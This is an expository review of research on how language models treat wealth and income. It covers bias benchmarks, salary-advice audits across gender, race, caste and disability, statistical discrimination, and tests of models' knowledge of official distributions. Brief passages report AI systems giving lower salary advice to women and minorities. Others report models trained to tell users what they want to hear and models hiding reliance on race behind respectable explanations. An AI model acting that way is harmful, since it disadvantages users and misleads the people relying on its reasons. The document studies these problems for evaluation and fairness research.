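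Many of these questions have no answer until researchers say what they want to measure. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) ask researchers who study generative AI to write an explicit definition before they build a test. They criticise two widely used benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for leaving it unclear whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. The ambiguity matters for wealth because researchers need official statistics to identify stereotypes only if a stereotype has to be false.

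Changing the definition of what is being measured can also turn a good result into a bad one. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a measure of socioeconomic status in the United States should correlate with race because of the country's history, and that a measure without that correlation would be suspect. If the PAR were meant to capture a model's picture of American finances, BERT's almost identical figures for every race would be a bad sign, even though they nearly meet the equal-association standard.

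Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied two of these checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They reasoned that two tests of the same thing should rank models in a similar order, but benchmarks for bias often did not. Results for race and gender on the same benchmark were more alike than results for gender on two different benchmarks, so the design of a test seemed to affect the results more than the prejudice it was meant to detect.

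In one of the benchmarks, DecodingTrust-Fair, the model reads a person's attributes, including race, gender, age and education, and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its score gets worse as the share of "yes" answers differs more between groups. Desai and colleagues found that the benchmark's rankings of models correlated more strongly with those of knowledge tests than with those of other bias tests. The average correlation was 0.14 higher in absolute value, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.24. The correlation with knowledge was negative, so models that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to look more biased, probably because they had learned more about real differences in earnings. Low scores on DecodingTrust-Fair could therefore reflect prejudice, accurate information or both.

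### Harm without belief

Supporters of bias testing make the strong counterargument that an association can do harm whether or not it is a belief. If a chatbot writes advertisements in which widows are always short of money, readers see the same advertisements whether or not the model believes that widows are poor. *Contextual StereoSet* concedes that its scores may reflect knowledge of stereotypes rather than "true" beliefs, but argues that they still matter because a model whose judgments shift with the context will behave differently in real applications.

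This reply is right about harm, but if the concern is harmful text, researchers need to examine the text that people receive. A PAR of 0.8 is weak evidence about that text because the words on the two lists may together account for only a small part of the probability.

Another reply is that psychologists also study human stereotypes indirectly, because people may hide their opinions or be unaware of them. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words and faces when two categories share a key. If a slow response can be evidence of a stereotype in a person, a word probability might be evidence of one in a model. However, psychologists have argued for decades about how well this test predicts behaviour, and an indirect test of a model needs to be checked for the same thing. Wallach and colleagues warn against simply transferring tests designed for humans to AI systems.

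The question of belief still matters when a model's associations could cause harm. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants, recommends some of them and explains its choices. It could rely on race or gender while giving respectable reasons. An employer who read only the explanations would never find out, so Herrmann and Levinstein want a way to measure what the model represents internally.

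### Refusals and even answers

Companies train chatbots to give responses that people rate highly, which Herrmann and Levinstein say makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. For questions about race and money, that may mean declining to answer or saying that all groups are alike. This training changes the model's text, but the text alone can't show whether the underlying association is gone. A model that declines to say whether widows are poor might still give "poor" a high probability in an ordinary story about a widow.

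Refusals also distort the counts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only half of the 50 prompts about explicitly Black people, with an upper-class share of 84 percent. If it had answered all 50, that share could have been anywhere from 42 percent (21 of 50) to 92 percent (46 of 50). Even the lower figure is far above the reference share of 9 percent, so the finding holds. For explicitly white people, whom Claude always refused to describe, the possible range is 0 to 100 percent. Kumar and colleagues counted refusals as unbiased in their study of social class, but reporting such ranges would be more informative. *Contextual StereoSet* avoided the problem because the models it tested answered almost every question, with no difference in response rate between contexts.

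An even split between answers is just as hard to interpret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey on subjects including income, education and health insurance. Many models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. Suppose a model picks A 80 percent of the time regardless of its content, and the question is whether a person's income is above or below the median. The model will pick "below" 80 percent of the time when that answer is labelled A and 20 percent of the time when it is labelled B. The average is 50 percent, which is the correct figure for the whole population, even though the model's answers didn't depend on the question.

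Averaging over the order of the answers is still good practice because it removes models' preference for the answer labeled A. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, the base models divided their answers almost evenly on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but tuning tended to bring them closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters.

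A model that gives a 50–50 answer about two groups' wealth may have no information, or it may have learned in training that an even answer is the safe one. Asking a question with a known, uneven answer helps distinguish these cases. If the model also splits evenly on whether someone gave birth last year, it is probably not responding to the content. If it gets that question right and splits evenly only when a question mentions race, it has probably learned to be cautious. With open-weight models, researchers can also apply a probe while the model is refusing, whereas users of most commercial chatbots see only the refusal.

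## The view that equal treatment of individuals is what counts

Suppose a man and a woman, both software engineers with the same experience, ask a chatbot what salary to request for the same job. It suggests $110,000 to him and $100,000 to her. Even if those figures match what male and female engineers earn, the advice fails the equal-treatment standard, because the two people differ only in sex.

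A model can meet this standard even if groups get different results on average. Suppose a model recommends $100,000 to every engineer and $80,000 to every nurse. If 80 percent of the men who ask are engineers and the rest are nurses, and the proportions are reversed for women, the recommendations average $96,000 for men and $84,000 for women, even though the model treats men and women in the same job alike. People who want models to help reduce inherited inequality may find this standard too weak.

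An average gap of zero does not guarantee equal treatment. A model that recommends salaries $5,000 higher for women than for men in half of all jobs and $5,000 lower in the other half has no average gap, but it treats every woman differently from an equally qualified man.

### How an accurate average becomes discrimination

Economists call the use of group averages to judge individuals statistical discrimination. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory in the early 1970s to explain how employers could pay groups differently without disliking anyone. An employer can't observe how productive an applicant will be, and a résumé or a test is an imprecise guide. In Phelps's version, the employer therefore blends two pieces of information:

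estimate = w × (value suggested by the applicant's record) + (1 − w) × (group average)

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the record is more reliable.

Suppose the average worker is worth $100,000 a year to an employer in group A and $90,000 in group B. One applicant from each group has a record that points to $110,000, and the employer gives that record a weight w of 0.7 and the group average a weight of 0.3. The employer's estimate is 0.7 × 110,000 + 0.3 × 100,000, or $107,000, for the applicant from group A, and 0.7 × 110,000 + 0.3 × 90,000, or $104,000, for the applicant from group B. The applicants are equally qualified, but the one from group B gets an offer $3,000 lower.

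The blend reduces the employer's average error by moving each estimate towards the group average, since a very good record is partly luck. But an applicant from group B who really is worth $110,000 loses $6,000, while an equally good applicant from group A loses $3,000. A language model could do the same without anyone designing it to, if its training text mentions lower salaries for women and it uses that pattern when it advises a particular woman.

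The formula also implies that better information about a person should shrink the gap. The difference between the two applicants is the full $10,000 with no record, and it falls to $500 when the record has a weight of 0.95.

Arrow stressed that such beliefs can sustain themselves. If employers pay group B less for the same training, its members have less reason to train, and their average stays low. The statistic is then accurate partly because employers act on it.

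Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) apply this idea to chatbots in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. They argue that using group averages to advise people who have revealed nothing about their own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the averages are correct.

### The pension case

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the use of an accurate group average in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978). Women live longer than men on average, so a typical woman's pension cost the department more than a typical man's. The department therefore required women to contribute 14.84 percent more to the pension fund, which left a woman with less take-home pay than a man on the same salary.

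The Court accepted that the department was right about women's life expectancy but still ruled against it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids an employer to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex, and many of the women would die younger than the average man. They would have paid extra throughout their careers and received nothing for it. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disadvantage someone it does not fit. It added that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy by race or national origin. If accuracy were a sufficient defence, employers could charge by race too.

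Chief Justice Burger, joined by Justice Rehnquist, dissented on this point. Burger thought an employer should be free to rely on sound statistics because nobody can know in advance when a particular employee will die. He contrasted this with refusing women heavy labour because women are on average less strong, where an individual woman can show that she can do the work. A salary estimate is closer to the heavy labour example, since an applicant's record is evidence about that applicant. Even the dissenters' reasoning would therefore give little support to a model that lowers its estimate for a well-qualified woman.

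The ruling covered only unequal contributions to a pension fund run by an employer. An employer could still give each retiree an equal sum to buy a pension on the open market, and the Court did not make the department refund the women. A chatbot that advises a job-seeker is also not an employer. A company that used a model's lower estimates to set women's pay would be much more like the department.

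### Audits of salary advice

Researchers test equal treatment with audits, in which they send a model many requests that are identical except for a cue to the person's group. Born and colleagues ran two audits on job negotiations. In the first, they sent 6,000 open-ended requests based on questions that professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach. The candidates were 35 or 45 years old, worked as marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants, and stated their gender. The average recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men.

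The second audit sent 80,000 requests to four models and signalled gender only through first names and matching pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The pooled gap was $5,820, but it depends heavily on the choice of models, so the separate figures are more informative.

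The models also ranked 25 things that a candidate might negotiate. The odds of giving remote or hybrid work a higher priority were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was almost as large. The models more often advised men to seek company shares and help with relocation. When 500 American adults rated how strongly each item suggested a breadwinner or a caregiver, their ratings correlated strongly with the models' gender differences (absolute correlation of 0.71). An audit of salaries alone would miss these differences, even though company shares can affect a person's eventual wealth more than salary does.

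*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* used a much shorter request. The user stated an identity and a job, such as senior specialist in medicine in Denver, and asked for a single dollar figure to open the negotiation. The researchers repeated each request 30 times with four models, for ten jobs. They made 400 comparisons, comparing men with women, four ethnic groups with one another, and expatriates, migrants and refugees with one another. Of these comparisons, 27 percent showed a significant difference, well above the 5 percent expected by chance.

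The same researchers had also told these models to answer a knowledge test as a woman, a Hispanic person and so on. The scores differed significantly in only 5 of 720 comparisons. A company that tested its model only this way would conclude that identity made almost no difference.

They then combined the identities with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "Male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. This result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose the two extremes after seeing the earlier averages. "Expatriate" and "refugee" may also suggest different work histories, so the personas arguably differ in more than group membership.

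Most users don't begin by stating their race or sex. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a salary question to the end of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots. The question specified the job, location, education and experience, so the earlier conversation should have made no difference. They gave these texts to Llama 3 and Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and compared the answers across users' self-reported identities.

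Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White ones. Llama 3 recommended more to women than to men, the reverse of what Born and colleagues found with newer models. The largest average difference was just over $400. Some users may have mentioned their identity in the conversation, and the groups may have discussed different subjects, so style alone may not explain the differences. The cause matters little to the user, since neither a person's style nor an unrelated chat should change the market rate for a job.

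### An audit of Indian identities

In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) extended the method to groups that American audits leave out. They wrote 39,150 prompts in English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, for technology workers in India. The users asked what salary to expect after graduating, what raise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge as a freelancer. Each prompt contained one of 87 identities covering caste, religion, region, gender, disability, and city or village.

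Across nine models, the answers to two otherwise identical prompts differed by 20.2 percent on average. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest average difference, 8.1 percent, and Sarvam 105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, had the largest, 37.9 percent. Where someone lived usually affected the answers most, often followed by disability. In several models and tasks, people who said they had no disability got higher figures than people with an intellectual disability.

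The direction was less consistent for other groups. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave women less than the average for all genders, while Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave men less and non-binary people more, so no single ranking of favoured and disfavoured groups would describe all nine models.

### Audits of employers' decisions

Other audits give the model the employer's role. *Before a Human Reads the Name* used 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that combined two genders with six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. Averaged over the racial and ethnic groups, estimates for the male versions were $756 to $2,715 higher than for the female versions, or 0.98 to 2.82 percent of the female average, depending on the model and role. The fairness-trained role did not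 reliably reduce the gap.

However, the male and female versions differed in more than names and pronouns. One woman was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while her male counterpart was "technical" and a "technical lead". An employer might value those descriptions differently even if both people were the same sex. The researchers therefore swapped the descriptions between the male and female versions of 300 of the résumés. The table shows how much the descriptions and the names and pronouns each raised the estimate for four of the models, as a percentage of the female average.

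| Model and role | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41* | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19* | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | 0.45* | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Llama, recruiter | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Llama, senior expert | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
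| Mistral, senior expert | 0.47* | 2.85 | 3.32 |

*Not statistically significant.

The first column is the strict test of equal treatment, and the models clearly failed it in four of the eight cases. The descriptions raised the estimate in all eight. The part of the gap that comes from the descriptions would remain even if a model ignored names completely, and it could still hurt women if people tend to describe them in warmer and less technical terms.

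Language models can favor women in hiring but men in pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 120 résumés to seven models and asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Women were 14 percent more likely than men to get the job. Most of the models still offered women lower pay, but GPT-4 and Gemini did not. The study is based on a 2024 thesis and covers an older generation of models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

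Gerszberg and colleagues point out that the models' pay gap was smaller than the American one, but this comparison makes the models look better than it should. In the worst case, Mistral's model offered women in consulting 89 cents for each dollar it offered men, and the overall gap was under 3 cents. The paper's American figure was 84 cents, which compares women and men with different jobs and careers. The models were given the same résumé under a woman's and a man's name, so equal treatment would mean 100 cents.

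The widest differences come from Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*. They took 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job site and had six small open models choose between two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X and Ms. X, for an interview. Mistral's Ministral chose the woman 1.4 percent of the time, Llama 3.1 41 percent, and Google's Gemma 87.3 percent.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women for half of the jobs, and compared the advertised pay. The jobs for which Ministral chose women paid roughly 57 percent less than those for which it chose men. For Llama 3.1, they paid about 9 percent less, and for the older Llama 3, about 16 percent more. A model can therefore choose equal numbers of men and women for interviews and still choose them for jobs with very different pay.

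### Why the gaps differ so much

The 20.2 percent in the Indian audit and the 1 to 3 percent in the résumé audit measure different things. Nair and colleagues ignored the direction of each difference:

gap = |S₁ − S₂| / ((S₁ + S₂) / 2) × 100

where S₁ and S₂ are the figures for two people who differ in one identity. Suppose a model recommends $100,000 to a man and $110,000 to a woman for one job, and the reverse for another. Each gap is 9.5 percent by this formula, so the average is also 9.5 percent. The average difference between men and women, which the résumé audit reports, is zero.

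A measure that ignores the direction of a gap also picks up instability. Nair and colleagues checked whether the same identities ranked highest each time, using a score that is 1 if the order never changes and close to 0 if it is random. For English prompts, Sarvam 105B scored 0.12, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.27 and had much smaller gaps. Rewording the question could also reorder the groups. Much of Sarvam's 37.9 percent may therefore come from erratic reactions to small changes in a prompt. Erratic answers still treat the two people who receive them unequally, but they disadvantage a group as a whole less than a small gap that always runs in the same direction.

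A model forced to choose between Mr. X and Ms. X can pick the same one every time even if its preference is slight, as can happen with class labels. If asked for a salary for each, the same model might give figures only a few dollars apart. The advertised pay in the Indian hiring audit also varies between jobs, from junior clerks to senior engineers, so sorting women into different jobs can produce a far larger gap than paying them differently for the same job.

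The amount of information in the prompt could matter too. Born and colleagues deliberately gave the model few details about the candidates in their first audit, while the résumé audit supplied a full work history. Phelps's formula would predict a larger gap when the model has fewer details. But this can't be the main explanation, because in Born and colleagues' second audit, one model's gap was ten times another's even though both received the same requests. In the résumé audit, telling the model to use only the name made the gap larger in eight of ten cases, even though the whole résumé was still in the prompt.

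Finally, the task can change who benefits. *Before a Human Reads the Name* cites an experiment in which models given realistic details about an employer favoured Black and female candidates for interviews by up to 12 percentage points. Companies may have trained models to avoid rejecting women and minorities without similar training for salary figures, although none of these audits tested that explanation. To find out whether its system treats people equally, an employer has to test the model it will use on the task the system will perform.

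### Whether different advice could help

Born and colleagues consider the objection that the models might be predicting what people want. If women on average care more about flexible hours and men more about pay, different advice could suit more users than identical advice. They reply that the user has not expressed either preference, and that preferences partly reflect the workplaces people expect. They cite research in which women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms became more similar once people saw how much pay they would lose over the long term. A chatbot could also easily ask the user what matters most instead of guessing.

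A harder version of the objection concerns how employers behave. Suppose a company's first offer is $90,000, and it agrees to a request for $100,000 nine times out of ten, whoever asks. It agrees to $110,000 for 60 percent of men but only 40 percent of women, and otherwise keeps to its first offer. The average results are:

| Request | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $99,000 | $99,000 |
| $110,000 | $102,000 | $98,000 |

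The man does better by asking for $110,000 and the woman by asking for $100,000, so an adviser who gave both the same figure would cost one of them money.

This argument would justify different advice only if the model's figures reflected how employers react to salary requests. A pay gap in its training text is not evidence of those reactions. The same gap could arise because employers refuse women's requests, in which case a lower request could help, or because women ask for less, in which case they should ask for more. Lower requests might also lead employers to expect women to accept less, the kind of self-sustaining belief that Arrow described.

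Group membership is relevant to some financial questions. A woman who asks how long her savings must last should hear that women tend to live longer, even though *Manhart* forbids her employer to charge her more for that reason. The information helps her plan, and she can adjust it for her own health. In other cases, advice that helps the user disadvantages someone else. In the Indian audit, the advice from several models was that freelancers should charge customers from big cities more than customers from villages. This may earn the freelancer more, but two customers would pay different prices for the same website.

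None of these audits followed people who acted on the advice, so they can't show whether different advice helps or harms. Researchers could settle this with a trial that recruits women who are about to negotiate a salary and randomly gives each one either the target that a model gives to women or the target it gives to men with the same record. They would then compare final pay, the number of withdrawn offers, and how satisfied the women were with their jobs a year later. The objection would hold only if the women given the lower targets did better.

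Such a trial would need about 600 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if the choice of target changed pay by $2,400 and final salaries had a standard deviation of $15,000. A third group could receive advice from a chatbot that first asked about their priorities. To find out whether lower requests also reduce what employers later offer other women, researchers would need to assign whole companies or regions to one kind of advice, because a trial that randomises individuals compares women who face the same employers.

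## Do models know the official figures?

The Census Bureau and the Federal Reserve publish their figures online, so a model may well have trained on articles that give the income gap between Black and white households. Whether it learned the figure affects how to interpret a mismatch between its output and the official statistics. If a model exaggerates the pay gap between men and women in the salaries it invents, it may have learned the wrong figure or failed to apply the right one.

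### 169 tasks from ten datasets

Plečko and colleagues published the first benchmark for this kind of knowledge in November 2025. They wanted to test a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "humanity has found a universal way to approximate distributions". Statistical theory gives a reason to doubt this, because the amount of data needed to learn a distribution grows very quickly with the number of traits. Two sexes, five racial groups, four levels of education and six age bands make 240 combinations, and a survey of a few thousand families may include nobody from some of them.

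The ten datasets include the American Community Survey, the Survey of Consumer Finances and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures on occupations. The other seven cover health, medical spending, drug use, political views, university degrees and arrests. The researchers used the datasets to make 75 simple tasks, each relating one outcome to one trait, and 94 multi-variable tasks, each relating a yes-or-no outcome to between two and five traits. Three of the simple tasks concern salary (by sex, race and age) and three concern net worth (by age, race and education). The multi-variable tasks include home ownership, but not salary or net worth.

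The researchers ran the tasks with both versions of the direct question. In one, the model answers with a letter, and the researchers treat the probabilities of the letters as its estimate of the population shares. In the other, the model states a probability by picking from a list of bands.

### From a salary question to a score

The first step in scoring is to measure how far the model's shares are from the true ones:

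distance = Σ (group's share of the population) × Σ |true share − model's share|

The inner sum runs over the possible answers and the outer sum over the groups. The researchers then compare this distance with that of a baseline that gives every answer an equal share:

score = 100 × max(1 − model's distance / baseline's distance, 0)

A model scores 0 if it does no better than the baseline and 100 if its error is small enough to be due to the survey's sampling.

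Suppose the question is about a working woman's salary, and the options are A for under $50,000, B for $50,000 to $100,000 and C for more. A model gives the three letters probabilities of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, with the rest going to other words. Dividing each probability by their total, 0.90, gives shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent. For a man, the same steps give 40, 40 and 20 percent. If the true shares are 50, 35 and 15 percent for women and 40, 35 and 25 percent for men, the model's distance is 0.20 for women and 0.10 for men. With equal numbers of women and men, the average distance is 0.15. The baseline's distance is 0.267, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 0.15 / 0.267), or 44.

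The table compares this model with three others. All of the figures are invented.

| Model | Shares for women (A/B/C) | Shares for men (A/B/C) | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates the gap | 60/30/10 | 40/40/20 | 0.15 | 44 |
| Gives both sexes the overall shares | 45/35/20 | 45/35/20 | 0.10 | 63 |
| Has the right gap but makes everyone too poor | 70/20/10 | 60/20/20 | 0.40 | 0 |
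| Always picks the most common answer | 100/0/0 | 100/0/0 | 1.10 | 0 |

The best score goes to a model that shows no difference between men and women, while a model that gets the difference exactly right scores 0 because its overall level is wrong. The benchmark measures how close a model is to the whole distribution, so a low score doesn't show that the model is wrong about the gap between groups.

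### What the models scored

The main comparison used open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. The models included versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Phi-4. The table shows the highest average score any of them reached.

| Tasks | Answer letters | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 75 simple tasks | 22 | 41 |
| 94 multi-variable tasks | 17 | 33 |

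Models did best on arrests, university degrees, occupations and the American Community Survey. They did less well on the Survey of Consumer Finances, which suggests, but only weakly, that they knew less about wealth than about income. The scores are averages for whole datasets, so a model could do well on the census tasks overall and still be poor at salaries. Salary accounts for three of the twelve census tasks, alongside employment and education. Net worth accounts for three of the fifteen simple tasks on consumer finances, alongside debt, home ownership and spending on food.

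The researchers also tested two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 63 of the multi-variable tasks, using stated probabilities. Both did better than the open-weight models. A baseline that gives every group the correct overall share, like the second model in the invented example, averaged 46. The researchers write that if this baseline counted as zero, every model they tested would score close to zero.

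Plečko and colleagues conclude that language models lack robust knowledge of real-world distributions. The models they tested all date from April 2025 or earlier, so the conclusion does not necessarily apply to the much stronger models of late 2026. On an earlier version of the benchmark, from May 2025, the best model fell 83 points short of a perfect score, but that version used a different list of tasks, so the later figure of 22 is not evidence of progress.

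### Whether the scoring is fair

An equal-shares baseline makes some questions much easier than others. Suppose 2 percent of a group has used heroin and a model estimates 10 percent. The baseline is 50 percent, so the model scores 83 points even though its estimate is five times the true figure. Questions about salary bands of similar size are harder, because equal shares are close to the true figures.

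For the multi-variable tasks, the researchers added a second baseline, in which everyone has the more common outcome, and used whichever baseline was closer to the truth. In the heroin example, a baseline of zero is only 2 percentage points off, so the same answer of 10 percent would score 0. This change may explain part of the drop between the simple and the multi-variable tasks. It can also penalise a model for picking the right band. If the true share is 1 percent and the model picks "0%–5%", its answer counts as 2.5 percent, which is further from the truth than the baseline of zero.

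The baseline that scored 46 is even stricter, because it takes the correct overall share directly from the survey, while a model has to have learned that number. A model can do worse than this baseline and still have learned a lot about how groups differ, as the third model in the invented example has.

Some of the questions also don't specify a country or a year, including the marijuana question and an example from the May 2025 version about the sex of a software engineer. A model could give a good answer for the world, or for 2015, and lose points. Inflation alone moves people into higher salary bands every year.

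The "true" shares in the multi-variable tasks are estimates. Few surveys have enough people in every combination of age, sex, race and education, so the researchers trained a statistical model to fill in the shares. This method is sensible, but a language model's measured error on home ownership among young Asian men without a degree, for example, partly reflects the statistical model's error.

Neither method involves asking a model for a published statistic. A question such as "What was the median income of Black households in 2023?" has one correct answer, which a model could have memorised from a news article. The benchmark instead tests estimates of the spread of outcomes within a group, which newspapers print less often. The researchers also checked whether models had memorised the benchmark's questions. Models did not score higher on questions whose wording was more predictable to them,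 so the questions probably did not leak into the training text. But the check does not rule out that a model learned a table from the Labor Department's website, because it could do so without seeing the benchmark's wording.

### Whether search would help

Plečko and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 would do better if it could look the figures up. They gave it a web search tool and reran 11 multi-variable tasks on which it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all 11 again.

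This result is weaker than it sounds. Eight of the tasks were about marijuana, two about health insurance and one about cigarettes. They required combinations such as marijuana use by age, education and sex, which agencies rarely publish as a table, whereas median household income by race is in the Census Bureau's annual report and in many news stories. The tasks were also the ones on which GPT-4.1 had done worst. A score of 0 covers answers any distance below the baseline, so the model's answers could have improved a great deal without reaching it.

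The researchers say the finding needs more investigation. A current agent that can write and run programs might download the survey records and calculate the combinations, which would test something different from searching for a page that lists them. For income and wealth medians, the harder problem is probably choosing the right page. A search for "white household income" can return the figure with or without Hispanic households, and before or after an inflation adjustment.

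### Whether debiasing or training explains the scores

Plečko and colleagues checked whether training against stereotypes had lowered the scores by comparing the 118 tasks that mention race or sex with the 51 that don't. Most models did slightly better on the 51, but scores were low in both sets.

The comparison suggests that debiasing is not the main cause, but it can't measure the effect precisely because the two sets contain different questions. One set includes net worth by race and the other includes net worth by education, and models may simply have learned the figures for one better than the other.

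Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions comes closer to isolating the effect of training. On the multi-variable tasks, every tuned model did at least as well on average as its base model, but the scoring favours this result. Base models often divide their answers almost evenly, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with census questions. An even split on a yes-or-no question scores 0, which is also the lowest score a tuned model can get, however extreme its answers.

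The researchers also tried to teach two small models the right distributions. They sampled people from the drug-use survey and had Gemma 3 write a short story about each one, mentioning their age, sex, race, education and drug use. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,500 of these stories. When asked to state probabilities, Llama improved on six of the ten simple tasks about drug use and Mistral on three. Neither improved on any of the 33 multi-variable tasks. A similar experiment with the health survey had similarly mixed results.

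If a model learns so little from 2,500 stories in exactly the right proportions, it is unlikely to learn more from the same number of stories in ordinary web text, because writers don't choose their subjects at random. Models may learn more about incomes from articles that state the averages.

### The chance that one person earns over $50,000

An older study, *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), looked at income in more detail. It gave 17 models ten facts, such as age, sex and race, about each of 160,000 people from the 2018 American Community Survey, and asked the models to estimate whether each person's income was above $50,000. Unlike the marijuana question, the prompt stated that the survey covered US residents in 2018.

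Ten facts can't settle what someone earns, so a good model should often be unsure. The researchers therefore measured calibration, which means that the model's probabilities match how often things happen. Among all the people to whom a calibrated model gives a 70 percent chance of earning over $50,000, 70 percent do. To measure the error, they sorted people into ten bands by the model's estimate and calculated:

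calibration error = Σ (band's share of people) × |average estimate − share who earn over $50,000|

Suppose a model estimates a 0.8 probability of earning over $50,000 for each person in one half of a group, and 60 percent of them do. It estimates 0.3 for each person in the other half, and 25 percent of them do. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.125.

About 37 percent of the people in the test earned over $50,000, so a model that gave everyone a 37 percent chance of earning that much would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing a surgeon from a student. Cruz and colleagues also measured how often a model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen person who earned over $50,000 than to one who didn't. Guessing would score 50 percent. When the language models answered by letter, most scored between 80 and 86 percent. A simple statistical model trained on 1.5 million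 census records scored 79 percent. The language models had no such training, so they had evidently learned a lot about who earns more.

They were much worse at turning this into accurate probabilities. The table shows the calibration errors, where lower is better.

| Model | Base, answer letters | Tuned, answer letters | Base, stated probability | Tuned, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
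| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | no base version | 0.24 | no base version | 0.05 |

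When models answered by choosing a letter, instruction tuning increased the error in six of the eight pairs of base and tuned models. The base models' estimates clustered around 50 percent, while the tuned models' estimates were often close to 0 or 100 percent. The tuned Gemma models put nearly everyone above $50,000. Asking for a number between 0 and 1 instead reduced the error for eight of the nine tuned models, and GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

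Cruz and colleagues also write that tuning improves stated probabilities, but on the income question it did so for only half of the pairs. The safer conclusion is that tuned models do better when they state a number than when they pick a letter.

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about particular groups. Among people with the same actual chance of a high income, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B's estimates were on average 0.17 lower for Black people than for Asian people, and the tuned Yi 34B's were 0.13 lower. A lender that used these estimates with a fixed cut-off would hold Black applicants to a higher standard than Asian applicants. These two models were the worst cases; most of the others had no such striking difference, and some base models erred in Black people's favour.

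This study is also dated, since its largest models are from the first half of 2024. Its lasting contribution is its comparison of the two ways of asking the models.

### Forecasting a household's net worth

The closest evidence for current models comes from a forecasting test. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 32 tasks from six American surveys. One task, based on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed the same families since 1968, is to predict a household's net worth at its next interview, usually two years later.

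The prompt describes one household. In the published example, a 57-year-old white woman in the South lives alone, rents her home and has an income of $60,704. Her net worth was $17,000 six years ago, $10,000 four years ago, $4,000 two years ago and $1,000 now. The prompt also gives recent economic growth, inflation, house prices and share prices. At the next interview, her net worth was $2,000.

The researchers compare each model with a forecast of no change:

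relative error = Σ |model's forecast − actual value| / Σ |no-change forecast − actual value|

A value below 1 means the model's forecast is more accurate than the no-change forecast. In the example, the no-change forecast is $1,000, which is $1,000 too low. A model that continued the downward trend to zero would be $2,000 too low, so its relative error would be 2. Because the formula adds up dollars across households, a rich family whose wealth changes by $200,000 counts as much as 200 families like this one.

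On the 18 tasks with numerical answers, which include net worth, Fable 5.1 had an average relative error of 0.88 and GPT-6 Astra 0.92. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, had 1.30, which is worse than repeating the last known value. A conventional statistical method trained separately on each task did best, with 0.81. These averages also include spending and earnings, so they don't show how well any model forecast net worth.

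Memorised survey data does not seem to explain the results overall, because the models did about as well on data released after their training ended. This check can't cover net worth, since the newest wave of the wealth data is from 2021.

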